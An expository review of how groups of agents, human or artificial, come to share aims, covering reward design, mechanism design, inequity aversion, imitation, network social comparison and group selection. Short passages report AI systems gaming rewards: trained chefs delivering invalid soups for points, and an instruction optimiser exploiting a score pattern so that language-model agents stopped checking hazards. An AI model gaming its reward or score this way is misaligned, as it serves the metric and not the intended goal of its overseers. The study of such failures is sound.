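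The designers set the goal and the rewards, and the learning routers chose routes that almost always avoided the paradox. Across all the networks, total routing cost was up to 32 per cent higher with cheapest-path routing than with the learning routers. But to imitate a better learning program, Wolpert and Tumer let a version of the algorithm that knew all the loads make some of the learning routers' decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did about as well as cheapest-path routing in the six-sided network and worse in a larger one. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the reward is well designed than that simple routers can learn from it.

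### Agents that can leave or lie

A company, unlike a router programmed with a reward, can leave a market if a regulator's scheme makes it worse off. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that taxes and subsidises agents under two restrictions. Individual rationality requires every agent to end up with at least a baseline payoff, such as its payoff at the equilibrium without regulation. Budget balance requires taxes and subsidies to sum to zero.

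In one of the paper's examples, two selfish agents settle at payoffs of 0 and −16. The highest total comes from a state that gives them 12 and −20, which the second agent would reject. If the regulator moves 8 from the first agent to the second, they end with 4 and −12, each 4 more than in the selfish outcome.

Transfers only move payoffs around, so the regulator cannot protect everyone from loss if the total falls below the baseline. For three or more agents whose payoffs meet certain conditions, Yan and colleagues prove that this is the only limit on the social welfare the regulator can reach. With two agents, a further constraint may lower that limit. They also find an "agent priority paradox", in which a regulator that gives one agent's payoff much more weight than the others' may choose a state whose total only equals the baseline. That leaves no surplus to share, so every agent, including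 the favoured one, stays at its baseline payoff.

A designer may also not know what the agents want. Suppose three departments prefer shared budgets of 2, 5 and 6 million. If the head office averages their reports, the third department can claim to want 11 million and get 6. If the office takes the median, honest reports give 5 million, and the third department cannot raise this by exaggerating. Mechanism design and active systems theory, the two traditions that Novikov compares, both look for rules that give agents no reason to misreport what they want. Active systems theorists have shown how to convert averaging into a median rule that gives the same result as averaging would after all the agents had exaggerated as much as they found useful.

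Such rules are not always available. The median works because each department prefers amounts closer to its ideal. If agents may rank outcomes in any order and a rule can select any of three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that some agent can sometimes gain by lying, unless the rule always picks the same agent's favorite.

The two traditions also differ in what they assume the principal knows. In classical mechanism design, the principal typically knows how likely each set of agent preferences is and judges a rule by its average result. In active systems theory, the principal often knows only the range of possible preferences and judges a rule by its worst result. This approach is safer for a principal that has never dealt with the agents before, but it can lead to cautious rules.

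### Describing the goal and leaving the details to software

Other researchers want designers to state the collective goal and let software work out what each agent should do. *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems* (Casadei, 2026) proposes programming the collective directly, without rewards. For example, a programmer can tell a whole swarm of robots to cover an area evenly, and software translates the command into local instructions for each robot. This already works for spatial patterns in dense, well-connected groups. Casadei doubts that it suits groups of very different agents, and finds that the field still lacks both a theory and a principled practice.

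In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) expect people to state goals in ordinary language and language models to write the rewards. They argue that hand-written rewards often go wrong, and imagine furniture-building robots that learn to pick up and drop the same screw for points. Their best evidence comes from single agents. Rewards written by GPT-4 beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 robotics tasks. They propose experiments with groups of agents but do not run them. They also concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of one another's way or actively helping.

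Urgun and Gungor (2026) tested the idea on groups in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. In one of their tasks, a cooking game, one chef passes ingredients over a counter and the other cooks them, and the team scores 20 points for each three-onion soup it delivers. The game's built-in training reward also gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. Chefs trained on this reward delivered 407 soups. None were valid, and 386 contained only one onion.

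The language model GPT-6.1 Sol then revised the reward, using measurements of which actions the reward encouraged. Chefs trained on the new reward scored 87.2 on average, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward and 37.3 when the model worked without the measurements. Scores varied so much across the five training runs that the lead over the hand-written reward could be due to chance.

Dividing the credit differently had a much clearer effect. When Urgun and Gungor gave all the credit for placing an ingredient to the chef who placed it, without changing the team's total, the score fell to 0.4. The other chef no longer earned anything from those placements and stopped supplying ingredients.

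In each approach, somebody outside the group supplies the goal, but the designers need different kinds of knowledge:

| Approach | What the designer must know | What the designer can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Difference utility (Wolpert and Tumer) | G, with and without each agent's action | The best joint behaviour |
| Balanced taxes and subsidies (Yan and colleagues) | Every agent's payoff function and current action | How quickly each agent responds |
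| Mechanism design (Novikov) | Possible preferences, usually with probabilities | Each agent's actual preferences |
| Active systems theory (Novikov) | The range of possible preferences | Actual preferences and their probabilities |
| Programming the collective (Casadei) | The goal, in a language that software can translate | Each agent's detailed instructions |
| Rewards written by a language model (Urgun and Gungor) | How to score the finished task, and which incentives to measure | The rewards for intermediate steps |

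### Does the designer know the right goal?

A group that serves G efficiently will do the wrong thing if G is wrong. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives an example from a game in which an agent can pay to look up a hidden hazard and warn another agent about it. An optimiser rewrote the instructions of the language model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's overall score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the rate of look-ups fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The hazard had always been the option with the highest visible value, and the new instructions exploited that pattern. Team success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

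Designers can reply that they can correct a score once they see what it produces. Malenfant did so by rewarding look-ups for the difference they made, and Muse then kept looking up hazards and succeeding under all three patterns. They can also point out that leaving the goal to the agents does not remove the problem, since someone still needs a standard for judging what emerges. That reply is fair for a data network with one owner but weaker for a city's roads, where people may disagree about whether to shorten the average trip or the longest one.

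### Can the designer compute the reward?

Calculating an agent's difference utility requires knowing what would have happened without that agent's contribution. Moghaddasi obtained this from a simulated wildfire fought by eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft). The simulator could replay any step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. The average burn score, which measures how long the land burned, was 20.9 per cent with these difference rewards and 26.6 per cent when all the agents shared one reward. The score was lower with difference rewards in all eight paired training runs.

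Nobody can replay a real fire to see how it would have gone otherwise. A program can try to estimate that outcome, but in Moghaddasi's experiment estimated credit did no better than the shared reward. Four trained estimators predicted the team's results well but gave individual actions 9 to 42 times too much credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* applies the same subtraction to teams of language models, where an agent is easy to remove, but removal can mislead there too. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), one agent combines the others' findings into a report. When the researchers removed a finding, that agent partly made up for the gap, so the difference in reward reflected this adjustment as well as the finding's value.

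The designers' best reply is that agents need the reward only while they are learning. They can train in a simulator and then act without the reward, if the simulator resembles the world they will work in. Some rewards also take much less information to calculate. To set a toll, for example, a traffic authority has to estimate how much an extra car delays the others on a road, and it can do this from traffic counts without replaying anyone's journey.

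### Does the designer control what agents want?

Writing a reward into a learning program shapes what it learns to do, but telling an already trained language model what it will earn may not shape what it does. Malenfant varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent deciding whether to look up a hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked it up when its share was just too small to make this worthwhile, and always did when the share was just large enough. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 97.9 per cent of the cases where it lost by doing so, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, although both understood the payoffs. This helped the other agent, but it also means that something besides the assigned payoff guided the two Claude models. Fable was not reliably generous either. In the full game, it almost stopped looking up hazards when doing so had a modest cost.

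*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found similar variation when it tested messages, contracts, payments, penalties and a mediator on six models in 1,535 games. The improvement in welfare ranged from 0.04 for one model to 0.31 for another. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a related problem in online marketplaces, where sellers that are language models react to the wording of their prompts in ways that the theory of rational agents does not predict. The platform also sees only noisy, biased complaints about its sellers.

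Designers reply that they do not need full control if they can make the desired action plainly the best one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language models told the truth almost perfectly under a rule that lets agents choose in random order from whatever is left, so that lying cannot help them. People may also accept a scheme that leaves them better off. In the public goods game, suppose each player receives 1.2 tokens for every token by which its contribution exceeds the average of the other three, and pays 1.2 for every token by which it falls short. These payments always sum to zero. A player now gains 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes instead of losing 0.6, and a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 10 instead of 22. Each player does best by contributing everything, and when all four do so, each ends with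 16 tokens instead of the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. However, someone must be able to collect the 12 tokens that a lone keeper would owe.

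## Social comparison as a source of shared aims

Paying players for giving more than others, and charging them for giving less, requires someone to collect the money. A collector may be unnecessary if people already care how their results compare with everyone else's. Judging one's own results by those of others is called social comparison. In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*, the psychologist Leon Festinger (1954) proposed that people have a basic drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they measure themselves against other people when they have no objective standard.

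In Festinger's theory, comparison pushes a group towards uniformity. People who differ from a group that matters to them try to close the gap by changing themselves or the others. When comparing abilities, people also want to keep improving, so someone who has caught up may try to get ahead and stay there. Festinger expected this to produce "competitive behavior to protect one's superiority". In *The Psychology of Competition*, Garcia, Tor and Schiff (2013) start from this passage to develop their account of rivalry.

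Later psychologists distinguished two responses to comparison. In assimilation, people become more like the person they compare themselves with, or see themselves as more like them. A colleague's success might make them feel more capable or lead them to copy what worked. In contrast, the second response, the difference grows, and the same success makes them feel less capable or envious. Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), in *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on*, found that contrast was by far the dominant response in six decades of studies. Assimilation was very weak even when experimenters had prompted people to think about similarities. The studies mainly measured people's feelings and self-ratings, so they do not show that comparison usually harms cooperation, but they are a reason not to assume that it will produce assimilation.

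### A dislike of unequal payoffs

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote comparison into the payoffs themselves. If xᵢ is the money that player i receives and n is the number of players, player i acts to maximise

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players. The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of player i, and the second how far they are behind. The weight α therefore measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), and that β is at least 0 and less than 1, since a player with a β of 1 would throw money away just to lose its lead.

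Suppose that three players in the public goods game contribute all 10 of their tokens. If the fourth contributes g tokens, it receives 22 − 0.6g and leads each of the others by 10 − g, so

U = 22 − 0.6g − β(10 − g)

Each token the fourth player contributes costs it 0.6 and reduces its lead by 1. The player therefore contributes everything if β is greater than 0.6, and nothing if β is smaller. With a β of 0.8, the player values keeping everything at 22 − 8 = 14 and contributing everything at 16. If all four players have a β above 0.6, full contribution is a Nash equilibrium, even though nobody has changed the rules or the money at stake.

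Everyone keeping all their tokens is also still an equilibrium. When nobody else contributes, a player who gives one token loses 0.6 and falls one token behind each of the others, which lowers its utility by a further α. A player with an α of 1 who contributed all 10 tokens would value the result at 4 − 10 = −6, compared with 10 for keeping them. The same reasoning applies at every level in between. If everyone contributes 5 tokens, a player who gives more loses money and falls behind, while a player who gives less gains money but dislikes being ahead. Any equal contribution from 0 to 10 is therefore an equilibrium.

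Comparison has turned the social dilemma into a coordination problem, in which the players will settle on the same contribution but their preferences don't determine which one. In the background section's terms, the group has an as-if goal of equality, which is met whether everyone has 10 tokens or everyone has 16.

The pull towards equality also lowers contributions more easily than it raises them. If one of four equal contributors gives a token less, each of the others does better by doing the same. Following saves 0.6 and removes the disadvantage relative to the first player, and together these gains outweigh the dislike of being ahead of the remaining two. If one player instead gives a token more, none of the others gains by following.

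One selfish player is enough to rule out all cooperation in this game. Suppose the other three contribute everything and the selfish player keeps everything. A contributor who takes back one token gains 0.6, plus α/3 for being less far behind the selfish player, and loses 2β/3 for moving ahead of the other two. Contributing is worthwhile only if 2β exceeds 1.8 + α, which is impossible when α is at least β and β is less than 1.

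Such players are common. Fehr and Schmidt estimated people's weights from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. They put β at 0.6 for 40 per cent of people, and at 0.25 or 0 for the rest. In a version of the public goods game where each token returns 0.5, a player needs a β above 0.5 to contribute. The chance that all four members of a random group have a β that high is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. This fits earlier experiments reasonably well, since 73 per cent of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the last round, but it does not explain why the other 27 per cent contributed.

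### Order of play and punishment

Sometimes the order in which people act solves the coordination problem. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Ben has a β above 0.4 and chooses after seeing what Anna did. If Anna cooperated, defecting would give Ben 5 and her nothing. He values that at 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 he gets by cooperating, so he cooperates too. If she defected, he defects. Anna therefore gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates even if she is completely selfish. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who chose at the same time as their partners.

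Players who can punish one another need even less agreement in their preferences. Suppose that after contributing, each player can pay 0.2 tokens to take one token away from somebody else. Three players have contributed everything and one has kept everything, leaving them with 12, 12, 12 and 22 tokens. One contributor, who hates being behind (α = 4), spends 2.5 tokens to take 12.5 from the player who kept everything, so both now have 9.5. The punisher has lost tokens but values the result at about 2.8 instead of −1.3, so the threat to punish is credible. A selfish player who expects this will contribute and get 16 tokens instead of 9.5.

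With punishment, one such player can make three selfish players contribute everything, provided its β is also at least 0.6, which makes it willing to contribute too. Punishment allows the dislike of being behind to sustain cooperation, which it had previously made harder. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter with groups of four and a return of 0.4 per token, roughly 80 per cent of players contributed everything in the final round when they could punish, but most of the same people contributed almost nothing when they could not. Fehr and Schmidt calculate from their estimated weights that about 61 per cent of random groups should be able to sustain full contribution.

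Universal keeping remains an equilibrium even here. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that is both equal and efficient, which makes it an obvious choice for people who cannot confer. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the formula about what people find obvious. The formula also depends on an assumption about whom players compare themselves with. In a laboratory, it is natural to assume this is everyone else in the room, but elsewhere the comparison group can vary. Fehr and Schmidt cite a finding that workers in non-union firms compare their pay only with that of others in the same firm.

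### Learning agents that feel envy or guilt

Fehr and Schmidt's players know the game and can calculate an equilibrium. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the same preferences to programs that had to learn by trial and error. At the time, learning programs did not cooperate reliably in groups of more than two. The researchers chose not to reward every agent with the group's total, partly because this would have assumed the altruism they wanted to explain.

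Groups of five agents played two grid games, in which an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grew in a field only if an agent left it to clear waste from a distant river. In Harvest, apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovered. Agents in both games could fine one another, which took 1 from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

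Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare its running total with the other agents' totals, with older rewards gradually counting for less. Some agents lost reward for being behind, which the researchers liken to envy, and others for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

In Cleanup, guilt helped the group but envy did not. Among five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected many more apples. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead, because it lets the others eat. An envious agent can fine those who don't clean, but a fine does little to teach them to clean instead.

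Harvest gave the opposite result. Guilt helped only slightly, while a single envious agent among five could sustain the orchard by fining those who took too much. Agents can avoid these fines by taking less, which also preserves the orchard. However, the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

Comparison helped partly because of its timing. An agent that strips a patch of apples is rewarded immediately, while the damage appears much later and is hard to trace to its cause. Guilt or envy produces a penalty as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When the researchers delayed this penalty, the benefit disappeared.

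The agents did not start out aiming to keep a river clean or an orchard alive, so their shared aims are more emergent than those of agents rewarded for the group's score. But Hughes and colleagues supplied the preferences, searched for the weights that worked best, and decided how many agents would have those preferences. Guilt worked only when most of the group felt it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. The results also depend on giving agents the right emotion for each game, and a group facing both problems would need a mixture.

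### Rivalry over rank

People sometimes compare themselves with others in order to rank higher, and the members of a group cannot all improve their ranks. Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez, in *Ranks and rivals*, found that people were less willing to maximise profitable joint gains when they and their rivals ranked second and third than when they ranked 202nd and 203rd. According to Garcia and Tor, in *Rankings, standards, and competition*, a rival near the top has this effect only by threatening somebody's rank, not merely by doing better on one task. Friends can be rivals too. Garcia, Tor and Schiff describe studies in which people gave less helpful clues to friends than to strangers in a word game that supposedly measured intelligence.

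Social comparison can restore a dilemma that private incentives had removed. In the four-player public goods game, multiplying the pot by 5 removes the dilemma for selfish players, because each token contributed returns 1.25 to every player. But a lone contributor gains only 0.25 per token while falling one token behind everyone else. If every player's α, the weight they put on being behind others, is greater than 0.25, everyone keeping their tokens is again an equilibrium. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, 70 per cent of people have an α of at least 0.5.

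Competition can also make a dislike of inequality irrelevant. In one of Fehr and Schmidt's market games, several sellers make offers to a single buyer, who takes the best one. The buyer gets the entire gain from trade, however much the sellers dislike unequal results. A seller can't prevent an unequal result by holding back, because another seller would make the deal, so each tries at least to be the one who trades.

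### Copying the most successful firm

Imitation can lead a group away from its best outcome even without envy or rivalry. Suppose three firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 130 minus the total number of units they produce. The table compares three outcomes in which the firms produce equal amounts. The buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

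| Output of each firm | Price | Firms' total profit | Buyers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (highest joint profit) | 70 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 30 (Nash equilibrium) | 40 | 2,700 | 4,050 | 6,750 |
| 40 (competitive output) | 10 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The firms begin at 20 units each and earn 1,200 apiece. They do not calculate their best choice. Each copies whichever firm earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally one tries something different:

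1. One firm produces 30 units. The price falls to 60, and it earns 1,500 while the others earn 1,000. They copy it, and all three then earn 900.
2. One firm produces 40. It earns only 800, less than before, but the others earn 600, so they copy it again. Profits fall to zero.
3. One firm goes back to 30. It now earns 300 instead of nothing, but the two firms that stayed at 40 earn 400 each, so it returns to 40.
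4. One firm produces 50. The price falls below cost, and this firm loses 500 while the others lose 400, so nobody follows.

All the firms make the same profit per unit, so when the price is above cost, the largest producer earns the most and the others copy it. When the price is below cost, the largest producer loses the most. Imitation can therefore settle only where price equals cost, which economists call the competitive or Walrasian outcome. Vega-Redondo (1997) proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that such imitators reach this outcome in the long run.

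In the third step, a selfish firm would have stayed at 30 because a profit of 300 is better than nothing. The imitator gives up that profit because its rivals are earning more. Imitation leaves the firms with less joint profit than selfishness would, since they would earn 2,700 at the Nash equilibrium. If the buyers are counted too, imitation has brought the market to its system optimum, though neither the firms nor the buyers were aiming for it.

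*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to a broader class of games, including the use of common resources. In a fishery, for example, the boat with the largest catch earns the most, the others copy it, and the whole fleet fishes until no profit is left. Here, no gain to buyers makes up for the loss.

The outcome depends on whom the agents copy. In models by the economist Karl Schlag, agents copy others who play the same game against different opponents, and markets with this kind of copying move to the Nash equilibrium instead. The damage in Vega-Redondo's model comes from agents copying their own rivals, because an action that hurts the rivals more than the agent who takes it looks like a success.

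The mathematical result is fragile. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that if the firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which they all act alike will occur some of the time. But when they gave people different costs in the laboratory, the competitive outcome still predicted the results well. So the tendency to overproduce when players can see their rivals' results seems more robust than the theory behind it. This tendency may not last, however, since players in much longer experiments have started by imitating and later learned to hold output down.

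### Comparison in a network

People usually compare themselves with those around them, not with everybody. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, model a population in which each individual occupies a place in a network and interacts only with its neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. In every round, each individual plays once with a neighbour picked at random. One individual then dies, also at random, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their own strategy. Their chances are proportional to their fitness, which is

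Fᵢ = exp[δ(uᵢ + λᵢ × ūᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is the individual's own payoff, ūᵢ is the average payoff of its neighbours, and δ controls how strongly payoffs affect survival. The comparison weight λᵢ is positive for assimilation, negative for contrast and zero for individuals who ignore their neighbours' payoffs.

A positive λ raises an individual's fitness when its neighbours do well, whether they are ahead of it or behind. It therefore resembles goodwill, and a negative λ resembles spite, more than either resembles Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality. A positive λ also differs from what psychologists call "assimilation", which concerns how people see themselves.

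To measure whether the network favours cooperation, Xiong and colleagues put one cooperator among defectors. If payoffs made no difference, its strategy would eventually take over a population of N with probability 1/N. The network favours cooperation if the probability is higher, which normally requires the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost, b/c, to exceed a threshold. With 50 individuals, an average of about four neighbours and no social comparison, the threshold is 4.57 on a random network where everybody has exactly four neighbours. It is 4.60 on a small-world network, which has mostly local links and some long-range ones, and 5.12 on a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links and most individuals have few.

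If everyone has the same λ and δ is very small, the threshold has an exact formula. For a network of 50 where everybody has four neighbours, and no two of these are neighbours of each other, it works out to

(b/c)* = (48 + 10.5λ) / (10.5 + 10.5λ)

Mild assimilation (λ = 0.5) lowers the threshold from 4.6 to 3.4, while equally mild contrast (λ = −0.5) raises it to 8.1. Contrast has the larger effect because the threshold grows without limit as λ approaches −1. At λ = −1, a neighbour's payoff counts against an individual as much as the individual's own payoff counts in favour. Below −1, a larger benefit makes cooperation less likely to spread, because the more the help benefits a neighbour, the more it harms the helper. Simulations with λ at 0.5, 0 and −0.5 agreed with the predictions on all three types of network.

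One individual can shift the threshold for the whole population, but this takes a much stronger tendency than when everyone compares. Xiong and colleagues gave a single individual a λ of 5 or −5 and left everybody else at zero. On the scale-free network, the effect was roughly proportional to the individual's number of neighbours. An assimilative hub made cooperation considerably easier and a contrastive hub made it harder, while individuals at the edge of the network had little effect. The most visible member of a group may therefore affect whether it cooperates more than the average attitude of the rest does.

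The average λ is a poor guide to cooperation in other ways too. The researchers drew each individual's λ from distributions centred on zero and then increased the spread. More spread made cooperation harder on the random and small-world networks. On the scale-free network, it made cooperation easier for two of the four distributions and harder for the other two. The averages may still explain part of this, because a sample of 50 rarely averages exactly zero, and stretching the values moves their average further from zero.

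Xiong and colleagues then used an optimisation program to search for the set of weights that gave the lowest threshold on each of the three artificial networks and on four real ones.

| Network | Members | Threshold without comparison | Threshold after optimisation | Average λ after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal links | 50 | 4.57 | 0 | 50 |
| Small-world | 50 | 4.60 | 0 | 39 |
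| Scale-free | 50 | 5.12 | 0 | 75 |
| Co-authors | 379 | 5.10 | 0.23 | 56 |
| Office contacts | 410 | 15.19 | 0.34 | 67 |
| Collaboration in a firm | 33 | 10.05 | 0 | 31 |
| High-school friends | 128 | 7.43 | 0.09 | 237 |

The best mixtures combined many individuals who were close to neutral or mildly assimilative with a few who had extreme weights, some of them negative. The average weight was positive on every network. These weights are hard to interpret in people, since a λ of 50 means counting neighbours' payoffs fifty times as heavily as one's own, and the researchers did not calibrate the weights against behaviour. The threshold formula also assumes that payoffs affect fitness only slightly, which requires an extremely small δ when weights are in the hundreds.

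The program found these mixtures because the researchers told it to make cooperation as easy as possible. They warn that the results are "cooperation-enhancing rather than welfare-optimal", since the model leaves out the burden of watching one another and the distress that comparison can cause. A threshold below 1 also means that cooperation can spread even when helpers lose more than their neighbours gain. In the optimised office network, for example, selection would favour an act that takes 1 from the helper and gives the neighbour 0.5. Every such act leaves the group 0.5 worse off, so the system optimum, measured by the sum of payoffs, is for nobody to help.

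Each individual's λ also stays fixed. Cooperation and defection spread between neighbours, but the attitudes that determine which one succeeds do not, so the model cannot explain how a population would acquire those attitudes.

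## Selection and the evolution of shared aims

Attitudes that help a group can spread without anybody choosing them, if the individuals who have them leave more descendants or attract more imitators. Selection is the spread of traits, rules or strategies in proportion to their success by some measure. In biology the measure is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. In a profession it may be promotion, and newcomers copy the methods of people who get promoted.

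Selection can favor serving a group, even though defectors in a social dilemma do better than the cooperators around them. The share of cooperators falls within each group, but groups with many cooperators may grow faster than groups with few. If the difference is large enough, the share of cooperators in the whole population rises.

### Losing in each group and gaining overall

Suppose that groups A and B have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in A and 20 in B. Each defector leaves 10 offspring plus 10 times the share of cooperators in its group. Each cooperator leaves one fewer than a defector in the same group, and offspring inherit their parents' behavior.

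| Group | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80 × 17 = 1,360 | 20 × 18 = 360 | 79.1% |
| B | 20% | 20 × 11 = 220 | 80 × 12 = 960 | 18.6% |
| Both | 50% | 1,580 | 1,320 | 54.5% |

The cooperators' share falls within both A and B but rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent overall, because A, where most of the cooperators live, produces 1,720 of the 2,900 offspring.

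Around 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taken up population genetics in London, published an equation that separates the two effects. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let w be an individual's number of offspring. Z and W are the averages of z and w in one group, and z̄ and w̄ are the averages in the whole population. If the groups are equally large and offspring always resemble their parents, then

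w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(Z, W) + average over the groups of Cov(z, w)

Here Δz̄ is the change in the cooperators' share. The covariance, Cov, of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For groups A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A's share of cooperators is 0.3 above the overall share, and B's is 0.3 below it. A's members average 17.2 offspring, which is 2.7 above the overall average of 14.5, and B's average 11.8, which is 2.7 below it. The covariance between the groups is 0.3 × 2.7 = 0.81.
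2. Inside each group, cooperators leave one offspring fewer than defectors. The covariance is −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 in both groups.
3. The sum is 0.65. Dividing it by 14.5 gives 0.045, the rise of 4.5 percentage points.

A group of 100 cooperators would leave 1,900 offspring, and a group of 100 defectors would leave 1,000. If the measure is the number of offspring, full cooperation is therefore the system optimum, and selection moves this population towards it although no member seeks it. This result comes from the offspring numbers and the uneven split between A and B, which the example assumes. Price's equation holds for any population, so it does not explain why cooperative groups grow faster.

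### Why the gain fades

If A and B keep growing by the same rule, with no limit on numbers, the cooperators' share of the population reaches about 69 per cent after seven generations. By then 94 per cent of the population belongs to A, so the difference between the groups has little effect, while defectors are still gaining inside A. Cooperators are in the minority again by the 23rd generation, and their share continues to fall.

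Cooperation can last only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups. Competition between groups is no help once they are all alike, and shuffling everybody into new groups at random may not help either. A rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed for help among relatives shows how much difference is enough. Helping spreads if

r × b > c

In the example, the cost, c, is the one offspring that a cooperator gives up, and the benefit, b, is the 10 extra offspring it brings the group, or 0.1 for each of the 100 members. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to have cooperators around them. The average cooperator's group is 68 per cent cooperators and the average defector's is 32 per cent, so r is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and rb − c is 2.6. Multiplying this by the variance of z, which is 0.25 when half the population cooperates, gives 0.65,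 the same total as before.

Cooperation therefore spreads in this example as long as r is above 0.1. In random groups of 100, r is only 0.01, because the only member certain to share a cooperator's type is the cooperator itself. If each group descends in equal parts from a few founders picked at random, r is 1 divided by the number of founders, so cooperation spreads when there are fewer than ten founders.

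Biologists argued for decades about whether to explain such cases by group selection or by kin selection. Some earlier writers had spoken loosely of animals acting for the good of the species, and from the 1960s John Maynard Smith, George Williams and others objected that selection acts mainly on individuals and genes. Both readings give 0.65, so calculation can't show which name is better. The kin-selection reading has the advantage of making explicit that cooperation lasts only if helpers keep meeting other helpers. Family ties are one way to ensure this, but r can also be high among strangers.

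### A partly moral preference

The cooperators discussed so far follow a fixed rule. People can usually recognize their situation and choose what to do, so economists have studied which preferences selection would favor. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews three decades of this work. In these models, individuals inherit preferences, the preferences determine their choices, and the choices determine their fitness. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, those who have it leave more offspring than rare mutants with a different preference.

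Let w(x, y) be the fitness of an individual who does x while its partner does y. Alger and the economist Jörgen Weibull found that selection favours individuals who maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × w(x, y) + κ × w(x, x)

Here w(x, y) is the individual's actual fitness, and w(x, x) is the fitness it would have if its partner did the same thing. The second term recalls Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act in the same way. Alger and Weibull call an individual with this preference *Homo moralis*, and its degree of morality, κ, lies between 0 and 1.

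The preference is stable when κ equals r, where r is the chance that a rare mutant's partner is another mutant. This result holds if partners cannot see each other's preferences, fitness and preferences vary smoothly enough with behaviour, and the possible actions form a bounded range without gaps. It covers every rival preference except those that could lead to the same behaviour.

Mutants who do z meet other mutants with probability r and otherwise meet residents, who do x. Their average fitness is therefore (1 − r) × w(z, x) + r × w(z, z). Residents with κ = r already choose the action that maximizes this expression, so mutants who act differently have lower average fitness.

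In one of Alger's examples, two people fish in the same lake, and each person's fishing leaves less for the other. A person who makes effort x while the other makes effort y has a fitness of (10 − y/2)x − x². The table shows what happens when both have the same preference.

| Preference | Effort | Fitness of each |
|---|---|---|
| Mild spite (a weight of −0.2 on the partner's fitness) | 4.17 | 15.63 |
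| Own fitness only (κ = 0) | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| Half moral (κ = 0.5) | 3.64 | 16.53 |
| Fully moral (κ = 1) | 3.33 | 16.67 |

The system optimum is an effort of 3.33. When partners meet at random in a large population, r is zero, and selection favours people who care only about their own fitness. If mutants meet each other half the time, the stable preference brings the pair's effort a little over halfway to the optimum. Pairs reach the optimum through selection only when everyone always meets their own type.

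Spite becomes relevant when partners can see each other's preferences. A visibly spiteful fisher is sure to fish hard, and a partner who knows this does better to fish less. Alger considers a fisher who puts a weight of −0.5 on the partner's fitness. Among people who care only about their own fitness, this fisher gets 16.02, compared with the 16 they get when paired with one another, so spite can invade. Two such spiteful fishers would get only 14.81 each. When fishers meet at random, the stable weight for this lake is −0.2, which leaves everybody worse off than selfishness would. When one partner's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, visible altruism is advantageous for a similar reason.

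Morality of this kind also differs from altruism. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or catch a stag together, worth 2 to each. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. If both are hunting hares, an altruist has no reason to switch, because hunting the stag alone would help neither of them. A hunter whose κ is above one half would switch, because the value to him of both hunting the stag, weighted by κ, is 2κ, which is more than the hare's value of 1.

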